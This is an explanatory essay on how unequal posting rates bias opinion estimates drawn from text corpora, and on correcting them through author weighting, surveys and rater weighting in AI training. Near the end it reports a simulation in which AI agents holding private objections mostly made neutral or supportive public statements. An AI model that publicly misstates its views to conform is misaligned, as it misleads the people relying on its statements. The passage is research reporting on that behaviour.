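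To turn these reports into weights, researchers treat recruitment as a random walk through the network. A long enough walk visits people in proportion to their degree, a fact Roga's proof also used. Salganik and Heckathorn used this model in 2004 to compare the sizes of groups. Every friendship between a person with HIV and a person without it has one end in each group, so both groups have the same number of these links. Researchers can therefore calculate the groups' relative sizes from their average degrees and how often members of each group recruit from the other.

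Volz and Heckathorn took a more direct route in 2008 and used each person's reported degree, d<sub>i</sub>, in place of the probability:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum x_i/d_i}{\sum 1/d_i}$$

In Gile and Handcock's simulations, this version was more accurate than the earlier one in almost all circumstances.

### Random walks on Facebook

A program that explores an online network can use the same weights, and it can count people's connections instead of asking them. Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues (2009) tested this in *A Walk in Facebook* with 28 random walks of 81,000 steps each. The people visited had an average of 338 friends.

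Facebook's account numbers were then short enough to guess, so the researchers could check their results against a random sample of accounts. They tried about 18.5 million random numbers and found 1.2 million accounts. The accounts with at least one friend had an average of 94. When the researchers weighted each person visited by one over their degree, the distribution of friend counts became almost identical to that of the random sample.

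The unweighted walks also gave wrong estimates for things that seem to have little to do with popularity. They overrepresented older accounts, whose owners had had more time to make friends, and gave the wrong sizes for some regional networks. The covariance formula predicts such errors for any trait that goes with having more friends.

Gjoka and colleagues also tried correcting the bias during the walk. Their program always accepted a move to someone with fewer friends but rejected some moves to people with more. This gave an average of 95 friends without later weighting, but the method needed somewhat more steps for the same accuracy.

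Another common method, breadth-first search, collects all of a person's friends, then all of their friends, and so on. On Facebook it gave an average of 323 friends, and its bias is much harder to calculate. Lee and Jo describe a later attempt that lowered the estimate to 85, about 9% below the true figure. Web crawlers such as Common Crawl's don't follow random walks either, because rankings, page budgets and blocked sites affect which pages they collect. Dividing by a website's degree would therefore not undo their bias.

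### When the weights go wrong

Weighting by reported degree works only if links run both ways, the network is connected, people recruit at random from their acquaintances, and they report their degree accurately. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) warns that real studies rarely meet these conditions. For instance, people may prefer to recruit close friends, and few can say exactly how many members of a group they know.

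If everyone exaggerates their number of acquaintances by the same factor, the factor cancels and the estimate stays the same. But if the café owner reports two acquaintances instead of four and the customers answer correctly, the estimate rises from 20% to 33%. Errors matter only if they are related to the view that researchers are trying to measure.

The weights also assume that the sample is a small part of the population. If researchers interviewed all five people in the café, a plain count would give the right answer, 20%, but dividing by degree would give 6%. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) found that this bias was substantial in simulations where one group was better connected and the sample covered at least half of the population. It proposed recalculating people's chances of being sampled to account for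 nobody taking part twice, which reduced the error.

Even estimates that are right on average can vary widely from sample to sample. Gile and Handcock simulated populations of 1,000 people, 20% of them infected, and sampled 500. When there were fewer links between infected and uninfected people, the variance of the estimates was 3.5 times as large. Starting the sample with only infected or only uninfected people also biased the results, especially in these more divided networks. Doubling the size of an ordinary random sample halves the variance, but *Reducing Seed Bias in Respondent-Driven Sampling by Estimating Block Transition Probabilities* (2018) notes that the variance can fall more slowly in respondent-driven sampling.

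### People with no text to weight

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 60% of the texts supported a view that 25% of the people held. The right weight for each text is one divided by the number of texts its author wrote, which is 1/36 for the 100 heavy writers and 1 for the 900 light writers. The heavy writers' 2,520 texts in favour then count as 70, and the light writers' 180 still count as 180. All 4,500 texts together count as 1,000, so the estimate is 250/1,000, or 25%.

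An estimate from a small sample of these texts would be less reliable, because most of the weight would go to a few people who write little. With 100 random texts, the weighted estimate would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a survey of 100 people. It would still be far better than an unweighted estimate, which is 35 points too high on average.

Now suppose that 450 of the 900 light writers write nothing. Only 45 of these silent people hold the view, while 135 of the other 450 do. The population share is still 25%.

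| | Everyone writes | 450 people are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | 25% | 25% |
| Text share | 60% | 66% |
| Share with each author counted once | 25% | 37% |

In the second case, the corpus has 550 authors, and 205 of them (37%) hold the view. Weighting removes more than two-thirds of the error but can't remove the rest, because the silent people have no text to weight up. Inverse-probability weighting requires everyone to have a nonzero chance of appearing, and theirs is zero.

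Knowing how many people are silent wouldn't help much. If a developer made the 450 light writers stand in for all 900, the estimate would fall only to 34%, because silent people held the view less often than those who wrote. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) describes a related correction, which averages language over Twitter users and then weights the users by demographic group. This correction would fix the remaining error only if silent people thought like writers in the same demographic group.

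The Facebook study had a similar gap. About 228,000 of the 1.2 million accounts had no friends, so no walk could have reached them. Gjoka and colleagues dropped these accounts from the random sample too, so the close match excludes almost a fifth of the accounts they found.

### Asking people about their contacts

Researchers can learn about people who say nothing by asking the people who know them. In *What Do Your Friends Think?*, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2018) studied polls that ask each respondent what fraction of people hold a view, assuming that respondents will answer with the fraction among their own contacts. They proposed choosing respondents by following friendship links. This deliberately uses the friendship paradox to reach well-connected people, who can report on more contacts.

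These polls can reduce variance but increase bias. Suppose 25% of a population hold a view and everyone has ten contacts. A direct poll of 20 people would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If the view is unrelated to who knows whom and the contacts don't overlap, asking the same 20 people about their contacts would cut the error to about 3 points, because their answers cover 200 people.

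If people who hold the view have more connections, so that 30% of contacts hold it, the contact poll's estimate will be 5 points too high on average. Its typical error would be about 6 points, still smaller than the direct poll's. But with 1,000 respondents, the direct poll's error would fall below 1.5 points, while the contact poll's would stay at about 5. Contact polling is therefore most useful when researchers can afford only a few interviews.

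Its advantage can also disappear when people mix mainly with those who agree with them. If two camps have no contact with each other, every respondent answers 0% or 100%, which gives the pollster no more information than the respondent's own view would.

Alipourfard and colleagues adapted the method to Twitter by asking people who follow many accounts how common a hashtag is among those accounts. Lee and Jo report that in simulated polls on a network of 5,409 users, the adapted method was more accurate than direct polling for most of the 500 hashtags tested. The simulation gave each user perfect knowledge of what the accounts they followed had posted, which real respondents wouldn't have.

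Contacts can report only what they know, and Krishnamurthy (2022) points out in *Dynamics of Social Networks* that some people may be reluctant to reveal their true opinion. Someone who hides a view from an online forum may also hide it from neighbours.

A training corpus already contains a haphazard version of a contact poll. Someone who writes "Everyone on my street keeps their dog on a leash" is describing many people, some of whom may never write anything. But the people who make such remarks are not a random sample, and some of them will have been misled by what they read on the forum.

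### Counting authors in a corpus

For training data, the simplest correction would multiply each text's contribution to the training penalty by one over its author's output. The penalty for the simplified town forum would then count the 200 supporters and 800 opponents instead of their posts:

$$L(q) = -200 \ln q - 800 \ln(1-q)$$

It is lowest when the model gives "loose" a probability of 20%, the population share, instead of 71%.

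No published pretraining corpus for a general-purpose model appears to weight or cap text by author. Researchers who study writing style use similar methods. *AuthBench* (2026), a test of programs that recognise authors, limits the number of documents per person so that prolific authors don't dominate. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) uses at most 250 documents per author, though some had written tens of thousands. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes a model trained by selecting authors first and then some of their texts.

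The minimum document counts in these datasets also exclude people who write little. *Consistent yet Contextual* requires at least 100 documents per author, and the 2023 model required more than 16. A corpus assembled this way would count each prolific author equally and leave out everyone else.

The closest test of author weighting comes from research that predicts facts about places from tweets. *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions* (Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of combining more than 1.6 billion English tweets from American counties. The first pooled all the words in a county, and the second calculated each user's word frequencies and then averaged them over users. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with official statistics and surveys.

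| | All words pooled | Pooled, without users who had over 500 tweets | Each user counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | .73 | .81 | .81 |
| Residents with a degree | .82 | .87 | .87 |
| Life satisfaction | .31 | .44 | .48 |
| Heart disease deaths | .72 | .75 | .76 |

Counting users equally worked best or tied for best, but just removing about 612,000 very active accounts gave most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that such accounts can still be useful if they don't dominate. The advantage was less consistent in a sample a tenth of the size.

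The results are encouraging, but they concern a different task, in which Giorgi and colleagues fitted their predictions to known figures. Their method could therefore learn that a word is associated with high incomes even if the people who use it are unusual. The study doesn't show that an opinion is as common in the population as it is among authors. It also excluded users with fewer than 30 tweets from the user-level averages.

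### Who counts as an author

Forums record usernames, but one person may have several. If each heavy writer in the group of 1,000 split their texts among three accounts, counting accounts equally would give 32.5% instead of 25%. A developer could try to link accounts by writing style, but that would risk unmasking people who chose to write under a pseudonym. The developer could also mistakenly merge people who write alike.

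Some accounts don't belong to a person. For *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"* (2015), crowd workers looked up thousands of accounts that had tweeted about flu in 2014. About 72% belonged to individuals and 6% to organisations, while 22% were no longer accessible, often because Twitter had suspended them. The researchers counted users instead of tweets when tracking flu and unemployment, partly because this limited the effect of simple spam. Counting users wouldn't correct for a spammer with a thousand accounts, because each account would count as a person.

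Statements by institutions are harder to weight. A dog club's statement could count as one voice, as 150 if the club has 150 members, or as none if the club never asked them. Author weighting could also make the model's estimate worse, because much of the best evidence about public opinion comes from prolific authors. If a reporter wrote 200 articles in a year, including one about the council's survey, each article would count 1/200 as much as a resident's only post, and the survey would barely affect the estimate. A developer could avoid this by weighting only texts in which authors give their own views, if a program could identify those texts reliably.

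Developers usually remove duplicate text, which can hide how many people have expressed a view. If 40 residents post the same letter against loose dogs, only one copy remains, so the developer would have to record who posted the letter before deleting the other copies. But if one columnist's article appears on 40 websites without comment, it should probably still count once.

Counting each author in the corpus once still overrepresents heavy writers, because crawling and filtering keep only some texts. Suppose each text in the group of 1,000 has the same small chance of reaching the corpus, independently of the others. A heavy writer then has 36 chances to appear in the corpus, while a light writer has one.

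| Texts that reach the corpus | Text share | Each author in the corpus counted once | Weighted by authors' total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 60% | 46% | 25% |
| 1% | 60% | 59% | 25% |

If only 1% of texts reach the corpus, counting each author once barely helps. The weights have to be based on everything each author wrote, including texts the crawler missed or the filters removed, just as respondent-driven sampling bases a person's weight on all their acquaintances, not only those in the sample. A developer who has only the corpus can't calculate these weights. The problem would be smaller if crawlers collected whole forums, since the corpus would then contain most of what each included author wrote.

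### Caps and capability

A cap on texts per author would be easier to apply than full weighting because it requires only a limit and a list of authors. If all the texts in the group of 1,000 reach the corpus, a cap of ten lowers the view's share from 60% to 46%, and a cap of five lowers it to 38%. Only a cap of one lowers it to 25%, and that would discard 3,500 of the 4,500 texts. A cap of 250, like the one in *Consistent yet Contextual*, would have no effect because nobody in the group wrote that many texts.

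Full weighting keeps all the text but gives much of it very little weight. The light writers' 900 texts are a fifth of the corpus but would receive 90% of the weight, leaving 10% for the rest. If prolific authors write much of the useful material on programming or medicine, the model could become less capable.

Reweighting training text doesn't have to hurt a model's performance. The survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) describes a method that used a small model to set the weights of different kinds of text for a larger one. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points, and training reached the original accuracy 2.6 times faster. WebGraphMix also improved results by changing the mix of websites. But both methods were designed to improve performance, and weights that represent people equally might not improve it.

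Giving scarce text more weight also usually means repeating it. *XDoGE* (2025), a method for balancing languages, samples text in less common languages several times and uses less text in common ones. Its developers report that this doesn't degrade the model. Repeating one person's only post 36 times is more worrying, because the model might memorise it.

Weighting only opinionated text would probably take developers much less work. Ceron and colleagues found that about 95% of pretraining documents were politically neutral, so a developer could leave most of the corpus unweighted. This would do less to correct estimates of everyday norms, which a model may pick up from stories and passing remarks that no filter would label as opinion.

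### An experiment with two models

A direct test would be to train two models on the same corpus, one as usual and one with the text reweighted by author, and compare both with a survey. Nobody appears to have published such a test. A large forum would be a good setting if its operator could supply a list of members and a count of everything each had posted. Researchers would survey a random sample of members, including people who had never posted, about their own views and what they approve of in others.

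As in the regression test, the questions should cover topics on which heavy writers lean in different directions, and the survey results should stay unpublished until training ends. The researchers would also record how many followers each member had, to see whether degree matters after accounting for output.

Both models could start from the same open base model and train further on the forum, which would take far less compute than training from scratch. The topics would need to be specific to the forum, so that the base model didn't already have an estimate. Small base models are poor at stating percentages, so the researchers could give both the same brief training in this, using unrelated questions.

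Making some texts count far more than others could change a model's answers even if the balance of opinion stayed the same. To help rule this out, a third model would use the same weights, assigned to texts at random. If its estimates improved as much as those of the author-weighted model, the improvement wouldn't come from counting people equally.

In the example with silent people, if a model's estimate matches the share of supportive posts in its training data after any weighting, the ordinary model should put support at about 66% and the author-weighted model at about 37%, compared with 25% in the survey. Across many questions, the regression from the previous section should show c, the influence of heavy writers, falling towards zero in the author-weighted model. If the models' own positions changed but their estimates of other members' views didn't, that would suggest that those estimates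 aren't based on the balance of posts.

The researchers should also test both models on ordinary tasks to measure any loss of capability. They could then repeat the training with one news report of the survey added to each corpus. If both models gave the survey's figure after that, publishing more polls might be an easier correction than identifying millions of authors.

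## What pluralistic alignment should correct toward

Weighting text by author moves a model's estimate towards the share of people who hold a view. That is the right target when a user asks what most residents think, but users also ask for advice, arguments and help with letters. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. The model could present the range of reasonable views, adopt a perspective the user requests, or answer in the same proportions as a population would. Overcounting some authors causes a different error in each case.

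### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call the first form Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer could find these answers by polling people and setting a minimum level of support.

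Overcounting does little harm in the dispute about dogs, because support of 20% and support of 71% would both pass any sensible minimum, and the model would present both sides. The errors occur near the minimum. Suppose it is 10%, and the developer estimates support from text. A view held by 3% of residents, who each write 20 times as much as other residents, would make up 38% of the text and pass, while a view held by 15%, who each write a quarter as much as other residents, would make up 4% and fail.

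Overcounting can also create a false consensus. Sorensen and colleagues treat an answer as correct, and so not needing alternatives, if it is verifiable or if an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. If a fifth of the town supported loose dogs but each opponent wrote ten times as many posts as each supporter, 98% of posts would oppose loose dogs, and a model might present leashing as settled.

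A model that lists every reasonable view can make a fringe position look as common as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but this would help only if the model estimated that support accurately.

Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully reflects a perspective the user asks for. Suppose 400 of the town's 1,000 residents own dogs, and 140 of these owners (35%) want dogs off the leash. If each supporter still writes ten times as many posts as each opponent, 84% of dog owners' posts will favour loose dogs. A user who asked how a typical dog owner would react to a letter could then get the reaction of the forum's regulars. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite stereotypes, and overcounting frequent posters could produce one.

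Skewed text is less of a problem when the perspective that matters is the user's own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. A user who has said that loose dogs frighten them has given the model better evidence of their view than any corpus could.

In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. This suits researchers who want to simulate a town or try out a survey. Overcounting damages this form of pluralism most directly, because 71% of the simulated residents would support loose dogs instead of 20%. Sorensen and colleagues propose, as one remedy, training on more text from the target population. That could help where a group has little text, but more posts from the town's forum would only teach the model the 71% more precisely.

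Distributional pluralism is also an odd goal for a chatbot that gives advice. Even if it matched the distribution of public opinion perfectly, it would tell one user in five that dogs should run loose and tell the other four the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

Chatbots may already be moving towards Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard post-training reduces distributional pluralism. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing unhelpful content and combining several of the base model's answers into one longer response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to present several perspectives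 directly.

### Which population

Sorensen and colleagues ask which population's distribution of opinion a general-purpose chatbot should match. Suppose 300 people regularly use the park, some of them from outside the town, and 156 of them want dogs off the leash. Support is then 52% among park users and 20% among residents, so whether a majority is in favor depends on which population is counted.

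Residents of a town or country are the natural group to correct toward on questions about its laws and customs. They usually share a government, and pollsters know how to sample them. But this group leaves out visitors and foreigners who may be affected, and a model often doesn't know where its user lives.

A developer might prefer to represent its own users, since the product is for them. This would bring back part of the original problem, because people who use chatbots may differ from those who don't. The target would also shift whenever the product attracted new users.

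The moral case for counting the people affected is stronger, since it gives a say to anyone who might be bitten or fined. But nobody has a list of those people, the group changes with every question, and people who disagree about the park will probably also disagree about who is affected.

A world average doesn't tell someone how to behave at a party in Poland, though the world's population seems the fairest target for a product sold almost everywhere. Even the largest surveys cover some regions thinly, and in the 90-society study, models understated how much everyday norms differ between countries.

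When a user asks what people think, the question usually determines which population is relevant, and the model can name that population in its answer. Choosing a population is much harder for the model's default behaviour, such as how bluntly it words a letter when the user has given no instructions, because no population is a neutral choice.

### Training on survey answers

Once a developer has chosen a population, it can train the model on what a sample of that population told pollsters. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled SubPOP, a set of 3,362 questions from two American survey programmes. They trained four models on 3,229 of the questions, with answers from 22 groups such as people living in the South. For each question and group, training reduced the penalty

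$$D = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

where p<sub>a</sub> is the share of the group that chose answer a and q<sub>a</sub> is the model's probability for it. The penalty is zero only if the two match for every answer. In the town, the best probability for "loose" would be 20%, the same as with author weighting. But a survey can also include people who never write anything, whom author weighting misses.

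Training reduced the gap between the models' answers and people's by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives, including on topics and a survey programme that were not in the training data. For Llama 3 70B, the average distance from the survey answers on OpinionQA fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094, so roughly two-thirds of the distance remained. For comparison, the distance would be 0.178 if every answer had the same probability and about 0.031 for a fresh sample of people. Another method, which used separate models trained to capture different communities' viewpoints, scored 0.285, worse than equal probabilities.

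The target of the correction matters as much as the data. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on the World Values Survey to predict individual people's answers from short descriptions of them. The best model's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9% on questions it hadn't trained on, but the standard deviation of its answers was half that of people's answers. For Nigeria, it was 11% of the standard deviation of people's answers, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western, rich and democratic countries in the study.

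Scoring a model on accuracy rewards it for exaggerating majorities. In Ziaei's test, always giving the most common answer to each question scored 52.6%, and only one of the eleven models without survey training beat that. Training a model on the percentage of people who chose each answer, as Suh and colleagues did, should discourage this exaggeration. But rewarding a model for getting the distribution right may not be enough. When Ziaei tried such a reward on a small model, the spread of its answers fell to 21% of the spread in people's answers.

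Correcting a model's answers for some groups can leave other groups the worst matched. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three models with survey answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries, then trained each model on the five groups it matched worst. Training cut the measured bias of Bielik, a Polish model, by 16.8% and improved its match with all five groups. The groups it matched worst had been American before training, but afterwards they were all elderly Chinese groups.

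All these studies train a model to answer survey questions as members of a group would. They don't show whether a letter drafted by the trained model would reflect different assumptions about other people.

### Small surveys with model predictions

A less ambitious method leaves the model as it is and uses a small survey to correct its estimate. Suppose the council knows which residents own dogs, and the model predicts 50% support among owners and 25% among everyone else. Both predictions are 15 points too high. Since 40% of residents own dogs, the model's average prediction for the town is 35%.

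The council interviews 100 residents at random, and 22 of them support loose dogs. By chance, 48 of the 100 own dogs, so the model's average prediction for this sample is 37%, which is 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 from the model's 35% estimate for the whole town gives 20%, the true figure. The survey removed the model's bias, and the model's predictions corrected for the extra dog owners in the survey.

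The general formula, from a method called prediction-powered inference, is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_i\right)$$

where f is the model's prediction for a person, y is that person's actual answer, N is the number of people with predictions and n is the number interviewed. With random samples, the estimate is right on average however biased the model is. If prolific authors have skewed the predictions, the correction removes the skew without anyone having to identify those authors.

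Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, using three questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Estimates from model-generated answers alone were off by an average of 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the answers. With 100 human answers and a rule for how far to trust the model, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. Most of that improvement came from the human answers. Adding the model's predictions made the 100 human answers as informative as about 101 to 107 human answers, on average, and trusting the predictions fully gave less precise estimates than ignoring them.

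Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found similarly small gains across 83 American survey questions. Adding language models' predictions helped as much as surveying less than 3% more people. Predictions from conventional statistical models trained on survey answers helped as much as surveying about 7% to 12% more people. Wei and Zhu suggest that language models are most useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on.

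*QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from averages to parts of a distribution, such as the top tenth. A council could use it to estimate how strongly the most worried residents feel.

For the town, 100 interviews are far more useful than a better model. They correct only one estimate, but publishing the result would let models learn it too.

### Who rates the answers

A few people often supply most of the ratings that developers use in post-training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic model, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. If another 80 people had supplied the rest, each of the 20 would have contributed, on average, 16 times as much as each of the others. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) cites another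 dataset in which five people contributed half the feedback. According to *Data Bias Management* (2023), the same imbalance is common in paid online piecework.

Public voting sites draw on more people. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three each on average. However, 77% of the conversations were in English. *3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for AI-generated 3D objects, reports that 3.7% of its users cast more than 50 votes and concludes that no small group dominates. But based on its published figures, those users could have cast anywhere from about 12% to 66% of the votes.

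Most users of a chatbot never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a coding assistant had rated only about 0.6% of its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that people who click thumbs up or down on Claude's replies are a self-selected group and may mostly rate replies that were unusually good or bad. Surveys of raters can also miss less active contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) surveyed volunteers who had helped build a training dataset and found that most of the 270 who answered were men, but it notes that active contributors were probably more likely to answer.

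As with text, unequal participation skews the result only if prolific raters prefer different replies than other raters do. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its measures twice, first weighting comparisons equally and then weighting raters equally. The results differed by less than one point in every category. This is reassuring about that one dataset, but the measure didn't capture whose opinions the model would adopt.

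Overcounting should be much easier to fix in ratings than in a web corpus. A developer can record who supplied each rating and how many they supplied in total, so it can calculate inverse-probability weights, which isn't possible for most web text. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* recommends attaching a pseudonymous identifier to every rating, which would let outside researchers calculate the weights too. Weighting can't recover the views of people who never rate anything, so some researchers recruit raters instead. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) linked participants' ratings to detailed surveys about them.

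Even a representative group of raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed replies expressing different values to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range those answers covered.

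Developers usually generate the candidate replies by sampling a model several times. In this study, on average only 15% of sets of four such replies included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies together, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Recruiting better raters would have achieved little without also changing the replies they compared.

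### Whether everyone should count equally

An estimate of the share of residents who hold a view counts each resident once by definition, so a vet's opinion has the same weight as a teenager's. The dispute about weights is over how a model should behave and what it should recommend, where equal weight is only one of several defensible positions.

Advocates of counting everyone equally can point to elections. One person, one vote is simple to check, and it gives no advantage to people with free time or a talent for argument. But many questions have a factual part on which some people know more. Whether leash rules reduce bites depends on evidence, and a model should give more weight to researchers who have counted bites than to a vote. Prolific authors aren't necessarily experts, though, and knowing how often dogs bite doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable to give dogs room to run.

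Another argument, which could be used to defend the forum's 71%, is that people who care more should count for more. With 20% of the town in favour, supporters would outweigh opponents if they cared more than four times as much on average, just as they would write most of the text if they posted more than four times as much. But the 71% is a poor measure of how much people care, because posting also reflects spare time, confidence and a liking for arguments. Someone who stopped going to the park after a dog bit them may care more than anybody and never post. A survey can ask people directly how much an issue matters to them.

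Minority protection is harder to express as a weight. Suppose ten residents rely on guide dogs that loose dogs might attack. With equal weights, these residents are 1% of the town, and tripling their weight would raise their share to only about 3%. People who want to protect them usually want a limit on what the majority may do, such as a part of the park where every dog stays on a leash. A model could respect that by always mentioning the risk to guide dogs, however few people raise it. Correcting a corpus for prolific authors wouldn't produce this behaviour, and it could reduce the influence a small group had gained by writing a lot.

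These arguments are easier to handle if developers distinguish reporting a majority view from adopting it. A model can report that 80% of residents want dogs on a leash and still help someone write the best possible case for changing the rule. It can also advise against something that most people do. Developers who dislike a majority opinion have no reason to make the model understate its popularity, because correcting the estimate does not make the model adopt the opinion.

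The separation is less clear in everyday requests. When a user asks for a polite letter to a neighbour whose dog runs loose, the tone depends on whether the model treats the neighbour's behaviour as ordinary or as a breach of local custom. The model's estimate of local custom may never appear in the response, but a wrong estimate could make the letter too apologetic or too harsh.

### Flawed surveys and contested weights

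Surveys also have errors, because some people refuse to answer or are hard to reach, and the wording of a question can change the result. Wei and Zhu stress that combining a survey with model predictions doesn't correct for any group the survey missed. Some respondents to online surveys now also use AI to answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that there were few such submissions but that researchers routinely approved them.

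The odds formula shows how biased a survey would have to be before the forum was the better guide. If supporters of loose dogs were twice as likely as opponents to answer the council's survey, it would put support at 33% instead of 20%. That is a serious error, but supporters would have to be ten times as likely to answer for the survey to reach the forum's 71%. On topics where heavy and light writers agree, a bad survey could easily be less accurate than the text. A developer should therefore compare several surveys where possible and treat a small gap between survey and text as inconclusive.

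A deeper objection is that choosing a population and a set of weights is a political act, and that AI companies have no mandate for it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies work because they have ways of resolving conflicts among people with different values, not because their members share values. On this view, aiming for alignment may mean that one group imposes its values on others.

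Leaving the text alone is also a choice of weights, so correction is not uniquely political. In an unweighted corpus, people's influence depends on how much they write and how much of it survives crawling and filtering, and nobody voted for that either. Critics can at least examine explicit weights. However, this doesn't show that a company should be the one to decide.

Leibo and colleagues would rather have AI systems do what is appropriate in each setting, as people do when they behave differently at work and among friends. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant would follow different norms. This avoids a single set of weights for everyone, but the system still has to learn each community's norms. If it learned them from the town's forum, it would treat the regulars' idea of acceptable behaviour as the norm even for people who only read the forum.

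The objection is weaker against correcting estimates. Telling a user that 20% of residents hold a view, and naming the survey, imposes nothing on the other 80%. A developer could correct estimates first and leave the contested question of default behaviour to a more public process.

### The model as a widely read author

A popular chatbot is an author with a huge number of readers. It resembles the café owner because it is linked to all its users, most of whom are not linked to one another. If it overestimates support for loose dogs, it may give the same wrong estimate to everyone who asks, and other chatbots may well repeat it.

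Mistaken estimates could also change what people write. Reddit users in the survey said they were likely to post in about half of cases when they thought the majority agreed with them, and in 28% when they thought it didn't. Suppose both sides in the town know who is in the majority, and a chatbot then convinces them of the opposite. If they post at those rates, supporters will write nearly twice as much as before and opponents little more than half as much. Posts in favour would go from 2.5 for each one against to about 8, raising the text share from 71% to 89%. The new posts would give a model trained on them even stronger apparent evidence for the mistake. This is only an illustration, because the survey asked about imagined situations and didn't involve chatbots.

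Simulations with AI agents can't yet fill that gap. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated 100 invented group discussions and assigned 16 of the 20 agents in each a private objection to the policy under discussion. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the objectors' public statements were neutral or supportive. The instructions told these agents that they wanted to fit in, but most still conformed when YS removed both that instruction and the suggestion that others agreed with the policy. After one participant spoke against the policy, opposition spread widely in 48% of discussions for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models.

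The study measured how agents behave when a researcher gives them a belief and a setting. It had no human participants and didn't test whether a chatbot's estimates affect anyone's view of what is normal. YS cites earlier research in which people quickly changed their behaviour after learning what others privately thought. If people respond the same way to a chatbot, its estimates could spread pluralistic ignorance when they are wrong and undo it just as readily when they are accurate.

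The wording of the answer would then matter nearly as much as the number. "Most people are fine with dogs off the leash" doesn't show that the claim comes from a forum. A better answer would state that a council survey found 20% of residents in favour, and that the town's forum gives a different impression because supporters post more. Where no survey exists, the answer could describe the arguments on each side and state that the more common view is unknown.
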